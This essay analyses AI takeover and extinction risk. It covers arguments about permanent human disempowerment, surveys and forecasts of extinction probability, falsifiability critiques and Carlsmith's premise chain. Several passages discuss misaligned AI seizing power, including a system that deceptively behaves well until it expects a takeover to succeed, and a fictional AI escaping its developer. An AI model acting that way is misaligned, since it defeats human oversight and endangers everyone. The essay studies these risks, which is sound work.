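Nesov expects people to have good lives after they lose control. Factory-farmed animals suffer because humans want something from them, and getting it cheaply makes their lives worse. A superintelligence would have no use for people, so it would have no such reason to treat them badly. If it cared about them a little, it could make their lives as good as their share of its resources allowed. He compares this slight concern to how humans would feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not want it to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources.

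A reply under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, apparently by Nesov, roughly estimates a 20% chance of extinction, a 2% chance that humanity gets a large part of the reachable universe, and perhaps a 1% chance of outcomes that distort humanity in ways people would have rejected on reflection. That leaves about 77% for comfortable, permanent disempowerment. These are personal judgements, and Nesov says the whole argument fails if the AI has no concern for people at all.

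Nesov's figure for extinction may also leave out some cases in which everyone now alive dies. He uses "the future of humanity" to mean all the minds that will descend from today's civilisation, which need not include any living person. In the discussion he seems to allow that a stingy superintelligence might let humanity die out and recreate it later from genetic data and internet archives. Humanity would then have a future even though everyone alive today had died.

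One reader thought the comfortable outcome required the AI to value people by almost exactly the right amount. If it valued them slightly less, it would let them die out, and if it valued them slightly more, it would share power with them. This is less of a problem if the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for each thing it cares about. Keeping people alive might take a billionth of its resources, while real power-sharing might mean giving them a tenth. The second share is 100 million times the first, and an AI that gave humanity anything in between would keep people alive without giving them any power.

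Nesov argues that even with a good education and excellent medicine, such people would lose out because their share of matter and energy would be small. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so they could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge. In the very distant future, when the stars have burned out and everyone's supplies dwindle, a small share would also support fewer lives, for less time.

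Philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord count a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies. If the value of humanity's future is proportional to the resources it can use, and the machines leave it a billionth of them, humanity loses 99.9999999% of what its future could have been worth. Extinction would take away only the remaining billionth, so under this assumption the playpen is hardly better than extinction.

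Few people who had to choose between the two for their own children would agree. They could reject the assumption that value is proportional to resources. A billionth of the reachable universe is still about four galaxies, vastly more than people have now. If extra resources matter less and less to a civilisation that already has plenty, humanity would have lost fairly little. People may also think that the living have a stronger claim than people who will never exist if the machines take the rest. Whether an AI spares people could depend on how it values galaxies. If it does spare them, how bad it would be to live on its terms depends largely on how people value galaxies themselves.

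Sparrow's objection doesn't depend on any of this. People with four galaxies would still be unfree if an AI could take the galaxies back at will. He and Nesov would also disagree about what counts as success. Nesov expects superintelligence to govern humanity even if people completely solve the alignment problem, and he thinks the best outcome is for humanity's future to get a large share of the universe. Sparrow would still call people the superintelligence's pets if it could turn against them.

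Nesov concludes that people should wait. If AI systems leave humanity a sliver of the universe within ten years, humanity might have had far more by waiting 1,000 years to start its intelligence explosion. By the earlier formula for the expansion of the universe, that delay would lose only about one part in 5.5 million of the region within reach. Critics of a pause say something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy humanity in the meantime. Nesov replies that a world able to enforce such a long pause could probably deal with other man-made dangers too.

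Nesov's argument is less convincing for people who are old or ill now. AI might cure them or greatly extend their lives, and they can't wait 1,000 years for a safer version. Nesov mentions cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of later revival, and takes its unpopularity as a sign that few people seriously want AI soon for this reason. That is unfair, since many people refuse cryonics simply because they don't expect it to work. A seventy-year-old with an incurable disease could sensibly prefer a comfortable playpen in ten years to a free civilisation they will never see. But their grandchildren, who would have to live in the playpen too, may prefer to wait.

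## Why worry about an outcome that is uncertain?

Nobody knows whether AI will leave people dead, confined or still in charge. But people often prepare for events that will probably never happen. Most homeowners, for example, insure their houses against fire. Writers who warn about an AI takeover give four main arguments for treating that risk in a similar way.

### A small chance of a very large loss

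The most common argument multiplies the size of a harm by its probability, which gives the expected loss:

1. A danger deserves attention in proportion to its expected loss.
2. Human extinction would kill everyone alive, about 8.3 billion people.
3. There is at least a 1% chance that AI will cause it.
4. The danger from AI therefore deserves as much attention as an event that was certain to kill 83 million people.

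That is close to the highest estimates of deaths in the Second World War. The 1% is only an example, and people can accept the reasoning without agreeing on a number. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and other company leaders signed in 2023, contains no probability. It says reducing the risk should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear ...".

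The argument also applies if you doubt the probability itself. Suppose you are 90% sure that the people who worry about AI are wrong and the risk is zero, but you allow a 10% chance that they are right and it is 10%. Your overall probability of extinction is then 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. So you can think a warning is very probably mistaken and still have reason to act on it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, lists "we are unsure, so we need not worry" among the sceptics' most common errors.

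Critics reply that multiplying small probabilities by huge stakes can justify almost anything. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to save a thousand trillion lives in return. You are almost sure he is lying, but if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected gain is a thousand lives. If you trust him less than that, he can promise more. Almost nobody thinks you should hand over the wallet, so an argument for worrying about AI must also be faulty if it would work however small the probability.

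According to the newsletter Future Matters, Gregory Lewis's essay "Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian" points out that societies already take one-in-a-million risks seriously in aviation safety and asteroid defence. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is an expected loss of 8,300 lives, and the expected loss from a 1% chance is ten thousand times larger. The possible loss is also limited if only living people count. At one chance in a trillion, the expected loss is less than a hundredth of one life, and the same reasoning correctly implies that the risk isn't worth worrying about.

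The mugging is a bigger problem for people who also count everyone who might live in the future, because there could be trillions of them and the stakes then have no obvious limit. The writer Matthew Yglesias thinks it isn't necessary to count future people, since the danger threatens people alive today. However, when Eli Lifland made a rough calculation in 2022 that counted only present lives, he found that work on AI risk was not clearly a better use of money than global health charity.

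The philosopher David Thorstad found a further difficulty with counting future people. If humanity faces the same risk *r* of extinction in every century, the number of further centuries it can expect to survive is

(1 − *r*) ÷ *r*.

If the risk stays at 0.1% per century, humanity can expect to survive another 999 centuries on average. If it stays at 20%, the average is only four, so a higher estimate of the risk implies a shorter future to save. Writers such as Toby Ord avoid this conclusion by expecting the risk to fall almost to zero if humanity gets through the next few centuries, but they then have to defend that prediction too. The argument is simpler when it counts only people alive today, and then it mostly depends on whether 1% is a reasonable estimate.

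### A mistake nobody could learn from

Air travel became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers changed their designs. Learning from disasters this way works only if people survive and can still change things. After an AI takeover they would not have that power, and after an extinction nobody would be left to investigate. People would therefore have to prevent the disaster the first time, which means taking precautions before anyone can prove they are needed. If the precautions turn out to be unnecessary, a country that slowed AI down can speed it up again later.

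But people who die during the delay can't be brought back either. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths by speeding up medicine. Each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or 0.36% of the world's 8.3 billion people. Delaying for a year would save lives on average only if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.36 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in twenty, the threshold would be 0.036 points.

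This calculation treats all deaths as equal. Most people who die in an ordinary year are old, whereas extinction would also kill every child, so the threshold is lower if we count years of life instead. The calculation also assumes that nobody else builds the dangerous system in the meantime. A year of delay with no safety research could lead to millions of deaths without reducing the risk. Because a takeover would be irreversible, it makes sense to accept some precautions that turn out to be unnecessary, but each one still has to lower the risk enough to outweigh its drawbacks. Testing a model for a month before release is much easier to justify than stopping all research for a decade.

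Some researchers doubt that the first serious AI failure would be irrecoverable. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, expected in 2019 that AI systems would fail in smaller ways before they failed in ways that could cause extinction, and that people would learn from the smaller failures. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that nobody knows how such a system might fail, which is true but does not show that Shah is wrong. A better reply is that his reasoning fits accidents more than deliberate deception, because design faults often show up early, while a misaligned system that can plan has reason to behave well until it expects a takeover to succeed.

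The computer scientist Michael Littman objected in 2015 that designing specific safeguards for future AI was like engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. He had a point at the time. Since then, companies have built AI systems that researchers can experiment on, although none is a superintelligence.

### Knowing who will win without knowing how

Jacob Coxon has admitted that he needs to get better at explaining how AI would end humanity. In a post quoted in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), he called it "very difficult to convey specific scenarios". Many people take this difficulty as a sign that there is no real danger. The usual reply is a comparison with chess, which Yudkowsky and Soares make using the chess engine Stockfish. A novice can be sure that a master will beat him without knowing which moves will do it, and people could likewise expect to lose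 to a superintelligence without being able to say in advance how.

Chess players can say exactly how sure the novice should be. Each player has a rating, and if the opponent's rating is higher by *d* points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A novice rated 1,200 can expect to score about one point in 10,000 games against a master rated 2,800.

One problem with the chess comparison is that ratings summarise the results of earlier games, and humanity has never played against a superintelligence. The comparison also assumes that the AI will be hostile, whereas chess players know that they are opponents. And everything a chess player needs to know is visible on the board, while many real-world plans depend on facts that nobody can discover just by thinking. Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, said in Scripps News' *How AI could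 trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that an AI's attempt to create a new pathogen would be more likely to fail than to work. Otherwise, he said, designing drugs would be very easy.

*Will malign AI agents control the future?*, a page by the California research group AI Impacts, questions whether greater intelligence brings control. Cleverer animal species do not generally dominate less clever ones, and people own software that is far better than they are at many tasks without losing power to it. These examples are useful, but neither ordinary software nor other animals can make long-term plans for a whole society. Humans are the only species that can, and they now decide what happens to the others, often by methods those species couldn't foresee.

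The chess comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that not knowing how they would lose is no reason for people to think they are safe. It doesn't show that a superintelligence would win, let alone that it would fight. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains in Scripps News that the predictions of doom are not falsifiable, meaning that nobody could show them to be wrong. Anyone can test a prediction about a chess master by arranging a game. Researchers can't do that with a takeover, but they can test whether AI systems beat experts in contests with hidden information, changing rules and unequal resources. These tests would provide some of the evidence the comparison now lacks.

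### Who has to prove what?

Holden Karnofsky starts from his calculation that human-level AI systems could be numerous enough to defeat humanity, and uses it to shift the burden of proof:

1. If enough AI systems of this kind worked together against humanity, they could defeat it.
2. There are very few other things that could do this.
3. Anyone who is about to build one should therefore have to explain why it would not be dangerous, before others have to explain why it would.

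Regulators take a similar approach to new medicines and nuclear power stations, requiring the manufacturer to show that the product is safe rather than requiring the public to show that it is harmful.

AI Impacts says the destruction of everything is so implausible that predicting it requires very good evidence. It finds the argument that powerful AI systems will have bad goals and achieve them suggestive but "not watertight". It concludes that how likely the scenario seems depends strongly on how likely you thought it was, before hearing any arguments, that something would destroy the world.

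I think these positions are compatible, because one is about what to believe and the other is about what to allow. 

A drug company has to test a new pill even though the pill is probably not poisonous. Similarly, someone could doubt that AI will ever take over and still want its developers to prove that it can't. However, Karnofsky's rule depends on his first premise, which itself needs support. Applied loosely, the rule would also delay many other technologies that somebody could imagine ending the world.

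A more popular reason for demanding strong evidence is that every earlier prediction of doom has failed, but those failures can't show whether such predictions are usually foolish or usually sound. The followers of the American preacher William Miller expected the world to end in 1844, and in 1910 some people feared that gas from Halley's comet would poison everyone. Nobody could look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone who checks the record will find only failures, however sound such predictions usually are.

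That reply doesn't excuse failed predictions of disasters that people would survive. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. If he had been right, many people would still have been alive to confirm it. Such failures are fair evidence that people who predict catastrophes tend to exaggerate. The reply also weakens one of Karnofsky's arguments. He infers that natural disasters rarely threaten civilisation because it has survived for thousands of years, but if a disaster had ended civilisation, he would not have been there to notice.

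### Estimates of extinction and takeover

One objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that a tiny chance of an enormous loss should not dictate our decisions. This is a good objection if the chance of disaster is one in a trillion, but a poor one if it is 1%. Several groups have tried to estimate the chance, but they have asked about different events.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting political and economic events, debate for months. One question was specifically about extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* mentions only a figure near 3% and omits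 the superforecasters' lower estimate. Even a 0.38% chance means an expected loss of about 32 million lives, and it is nearly 4,000 times the one-in-a-million risks that Lewis wrote about.

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023 it asked what probability they put on "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, the results don't show how likely researchers thought extinction alone was. The question would also cover a human dictator using AI to seize permanent power, which is not an AI takeover.

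AI Impacts collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the same question had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can double when fairly few of them change their minds. Across 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

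The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a survey of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. Panel members were asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within a five-year period. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily mean extinction or a takeover. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's forecasts under two conditions. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the chance is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the chances are 1%, 5% and 10% by the same dates.

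Each set of figures applies to only one scenario. Someone who gave the fast scenario a 25% chance, and treated every other case as slow, would put the overall probability at 4% by 2100 (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). The experts disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and push governments to act in time, as Shah had hoped.

Estimates of a takeover itself are rarer. In 2022 Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of an existential catastrophe through a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, as Future Matters reported. Lifland, who summarised the group's forecasts, later co-wrote *AI 2027*, so the forecasts and that scenario are not fully independent. The 25% shouldn't be compared directly with the tournament's 3% chance of extinction, because a takeover might not end in extinction. If a takeover had a one-in-four chance of doing so, as Greenblatt estimates,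 Samotsvety's figure would imply a chance of extinction of about 6%.

A 10% figure can also refer to something much smaller than any of these events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 types of AI risk. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina.

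| Event caused by AI | Who answered | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 2100 | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% |
| Extinction or similar disempowerment | AI researchers, December 2024 | None | 10% |
| Death of over 10% of humanity, if AI progress is slow | Expert panel, 2026 | 2100 | 2% |
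| Death of over 10% of humanity, if AI progress is rapid | Expert panel, 2026 | 2100 | 10% |

Individuals often give higher figures. In an interview with the non-profit Palisade Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% in the same series of interviews. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits its interviewees are not representative. It found them through its own contacts, and many had worked on safety teams.

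Reporters sometimes change the event or the deadline. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade, which means by 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the deadline as "this decade", although the article gives it correctly. The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, is about extinction, but the article quotes Paul Christiano warning of takeover. He sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly in the very near term, and gives no number.

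Sceptics seldom offer numbers either. When Broad and Metz asked about the danger in *AI could possibly end humanity*, Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said "We are very far away". He worries far more about an escaped virus than an escaped AI, but he could hold that view and still put the risk from AI at 1%.

### How far should anyone trust these numbers?

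As Gold objected, nobody has a record of past cases to work from, so every figure here is a judgement. Forecasters have track records on other questions, but being good at predicting next year's elections may not make someone good at predicting what will happen by the end of the century.

The answers also change with the wording. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some researchers a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI. That outcome can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way, but the median answer was 10%, twice the median for the broader question. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the survey, report that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how they were asked. The newest survey shows a similar effect for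 dates. Researchers expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automatable until 2098.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects in part that asking about extinction may make it seem more likely. When other researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This is consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still be more concerned about something that is already happening. But it does show that a survey about extinction can't measure how prominent the subject is in researchers' minds.

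Who answers may matter even more. AI Impacts sent its latest survey invitation to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. The true share giving a probability of at least 10% would be about 4% if none of the nonrespondents would have done so, and about 96% if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone can't show where the true share lies between them. One reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had been less likely to open the earlier survey. The bias could also run the other way, because some of the most worried people work at the leading AI companies, whose staff now publish less and are probably underrepresented.

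Before a public event about existential risk from AI, an audience at Harvard answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chooses to attend, and partly to a change in the question's wording and to progress in AI since 2023.

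Agreement between estimates is weak evidence if they have a common source. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the AI Impacts question. The typical answer was about 10%. The models learned from text that includes the published surveys and much discussion of them, so they may only be repeating what people have said. People who have read the same surveys may be doing the same.

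In a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults in September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). A "moderate" risk could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another. Members of the public may also be reacting to how new AI is. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones."

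Forecasters have already underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. AI researchers have also kept revising their forecasts. In 2022 they expected machines to outperform people at every task by about 2060, and by the end of 2024 they expected it 18 years sooner.

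Faster AI progress could also bring better safety research, so forecasters who underestimated its speed did not necessarily underestimate the danger. But the median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 five times higher if progress was rapid. If the members of the 2022 tournament thought the same way, a correct forecast of AI's progress would have led them to give higher estimates of the risk. The superforecasters, who gave the lowest estimate, had been the most surprised by the speed of progress.

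## How specific must a scenario be to warrant concern?

Surveys of experts put a number on the danger but don't describe how the disaster would happen. In September 2026, some critics objected more to the missing description than to the number. In a CNN report also published by Scripps News, T.M. Brown compared the warnings with Elon Musk's aim of putting people on Mars in five to seven years. People can check whether Musk's company has a working Mars vehicle, a lander or a base there, and it has none of them. It is harder to know what to check when the claim is that AI will kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, who had complained that nobody could disprove such claims, told Brown that science requires falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

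Nate Soares thinks the details hardly matter, because a superintelligence would devise methods nobody has thought of. He worries less about an AI that steals nuclear weapons than about one that could start with almost nothing and build its own. Eric Xing calls such reasoning "handwaving". He doesn't mind it in conversation or debate, but he wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone writes laws. Xing's distinction is useful because how much detail people should demand depends on what they are being asked to do.

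### Could anyone show the warnings to be wrong?

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper thought falsifiability separates science from other kinds of belief. Some warnings about AI are falsifiable. The prediction that AI will kill everybody by 2036 will be proven false if anyone is alive in 2037. The claim in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would be proven false if a company built a superintelligence that left people unharmed. Yudkowsky and Soares object to testing this because they expect the test to kill everyone.

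Coxon's statement that AI "could" kill us all isn't falsifiable, because no observation would contradict it. Human survival wouldn't refute Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" either, but a dry day doesn't refute a forecast of a 10% chance of rain. We can judge meteorologists on hundreds of forecasts, which we can't do for human extinction because it can happen only once. Khlaaf is therefore right that nobody can settle the matter by waiting, but this is more often because the test would be fatal or impossible to repeat than because the claim has no content.

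Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research institute RAND, makes a more precise complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026). He calls the predictions "prophecies" that people present as expert forecasts, and says every one of them involves "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would lead to extinction. Hubinger gave a probability and a deadline, but his post contained no steps that anyone else could examine, so Vermeer's complaint still applies to it.

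In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects, as Gold did, that the 10% figure lends authority to a claim that no data supports. But the precision of a number is separate from the detail of a story. Hubinger gave only a number, and the tale of Sable describes a scenario in detail without estimating its probability.

Adding a story doesn't necessarily make a claim easier to refute. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer vague theory, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in the answer, but the book's story about Sable, a fictional AI, supports their complaint. Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the story's ending, so proving that Sable could never have escaped from its company would refute nothing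 they assert.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has tested forecasters for decades, asks them to tie each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, so that it can be checked later. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that this method is unsatisfactory for predictions that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to check them. As a partial remedy, Tetlock is now part of a project in which AI systems also forecast smaller disasters, starting with ones in which AI causes a thousand deaths or the loss of a billion pounds. People can observe those and see which forecasters did well. The same systems put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. A good record on small disasters would be some reason to trust these figures, but a weaker one if a misaligned AI would cause no small disasters while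 it waited until it could win.

### Are precise scenarios more probable than vague ones?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, tried to supply the missing detail. On 25 September 2026, Singularity Hub published his list of five ways AI might kill everyone, which CNA also published as *How would AI kill all humans?*. Walsh ordered the five roughly from vaguest to most precise, and argued that this order also runs from least to most probable.

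The vaguest prediction is that a superintelligence would take over in a way we can't foresee, any more than a dog can imagine a nuclear war. Bostrom's AI that turns everything into paperclips is more specific. Walsh objects that this scenario confuses intelligence with power, because the AI would need planning permission for its factories and would face lawsuits and protesters. He places engineered diseases next, and takes them more seriously because researchers have already used an AI model to design new viruses.

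Walsh's ordering seems to break a basic rule of probability. The chance that two things are both true can never be greater than the chance that one of them is:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every detail a writer adds to a story is another thing that has to be true, so it makes the story less probable or, at best, leaves its probability unchanged. If a story has ten steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, the probability is about 12%.

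People often feel that the opposite is true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked which was more probable:

- Linda is a bank teller.
- Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement.

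According to Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), 85% of respondents said Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. She can't be, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The added detail makes the answer feel more likely because it fits the description of Linda.

Some of the respondents may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. In *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, Collins quotes an account of an experiment that tested this. In it, 86 people ranked five statements about Linda, with 1 as the most probable, and each person saw only one of the two statements about her being a bank teller. The feminist bank teller had an average rank of 3.3 and the plain bank teller 4.4, so the longer description seemed more probable even to people who had no shorter one to compare it with. People make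 the mistake much less often when the question is about numbers of people, such as how many of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect in predictions of world events. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the Soviet Union and the United States would then break off relations. They asked another group how likely the two countries were to break off relations for any reason. The first group gave the higher probability. A reader of *AI 2027* could easily make a similar mistake, because each event in it explains the next.

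Walsh's ordering isn't necessarily an example of this error. The rule compares a story with the same story plus a detail, and his scenarios are mostly different stories. An engineered disease, for example, isn't a more detailed version of the paperclip factory. The exception is the vaguest item, "we'll never know." If it means that AI kills everyone somehow, it includes all the other scenarios and must be at least as probable as any of them. It can come last only if it means a method that no human has imagined.

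A short description can also contain more assumptions than a long one. "A superintelligence would find a way" is six words long, but the scenario can only happen if someone builds a superintelligence, its aims conflict with human survival, and nobody can stop it. A scenario in which a terrorist group uses AI to help make a disease takes longer to describe, but it doesn't require a superintelligence, so Walsh could reasonably think it more probable. However, it would not be an AI takeover, and it might well kill millions without killing everyone.

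Walsh's precise scenarios may also rest on mechanisms that scientists understand better. That makes estimates of their probability more reliable, but not higher. The probability of being dealt a royal flush in five random cards is known exactly, and it is 1 in 649,740. A well-understood route to extinction could be just as unlikely. Precision alone therefore gives no reason to think a scenario probable, and Walsh's ranking has to be justified by what each scenario assumes.

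### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) is more specific than a bare warning but less specific than a story. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, listed six things that would all have to be true by 2070. He gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it were true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

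| Premise | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, make plans, and understand how gaining power would help those plans | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
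| Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith therefore put the risk at about 5% in 2021. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

This argument includes no company or weapon, and its only date is 2070, but a critic can still dispute much more in it than in the claim that AI "could kill us all". Someone who thinks developers will find power-seeking fairly easy to avoid might lower the third premise from 40% to 10%, which would reduce the total to about 1.3%. Someone who is certain that the systems in the first premise will be feasible by 2070 would raise the total to about 8%. The two could then see that they dispute different premises and look for evidence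 on each.

Small changes to the inputs change the total a lot. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises it from 5% to 12%, so Carlsmith could have reached his later figure without a dramatic change of mind. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%. He also reported that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

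The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes the philosopher Carissa Véliz as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". For example, she cites nine forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe, against the superforecasters' 0.38%. Those figures exaggerate the disagreement, because the nine were judging the death of most of humanity by 2200 and the superforecasters were judging extinction by 2100. Carlsmith's range from 0.1% to 40% supports her much better, because it comes from one careful person answering one question. Even so, such a range doesn't justify acting as if the probability were zero.

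Carlsmith himself had doubts about the overall picture, which felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

### Does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Yudkowsky has called this method the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". He argues that anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously and distinguishes three problems.

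The steps may be connected. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is hard. If it is hard, each of three bad steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, every step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. But the steps tend to happen together, and the true figure is

0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 36.5%,

almost three times as high. Carlsmith tries to avoid this by assuming at each stage that the earlier premises have come true. People find it difficult to do that thoroughly. Anyone who imagines a world where AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power should also imagine having been wrong about how easily people would control them.

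The number of premises can also affect the estimate. Forecasters are reluctant to call anything more than 90% certain, so each extra premise tends to lower the overall probability. Carlsmith checked for this by rewriting the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also pointed out that using fewer premises can hide conditions that have to be met.

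The conclusion could also be true even if a premise is false. For example, a company with no strong commercial incentive might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. So Carlsmith treats his figure as a lower limit on the risk of this type of catastrophe and would add a percentage point or two.

Several routes together can make an unlikely outcome fairly likely. If there were ten independent routes to a takeover, each with a 3% chance, the chance that at least one of them led there would be

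1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

This is the best argument for Soares's indifference to details. Even if a critic showed that each route to takeover is improbable, they could still be wrong to feel safe.

Most routes to an AI takeover are not independent, however, because they start with the same event, the arrival of a misaligned AI that is capable enough to try. Suppose that event has a 10% chance, and each of the ten routes then has an independent 30% chance of working. Each route again has a 3% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 9.7%. Even a thousand routes could not raise it above 10%. A long list of possible methods therefore strengthens the case that a hostile superintelligence would win, but not the case that people will build one or that it will be hostile.

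Splitting a danger into the alternative ways it could happen can make people overestimate its probability. In one experiment, people put the chance that an American would die of cancer at 18%, of a heart attack at 22% and of other natural causes at 33%, for a total of 73%. Others, asked about natural causes as a whole, said 58%. A list of ten takeover scenarios may likewise leave readers with too high an estimate. Splitting a danger into successive steps tends to have the opposite effect, so a careful estimator would try both methods.

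### What is the detail for?

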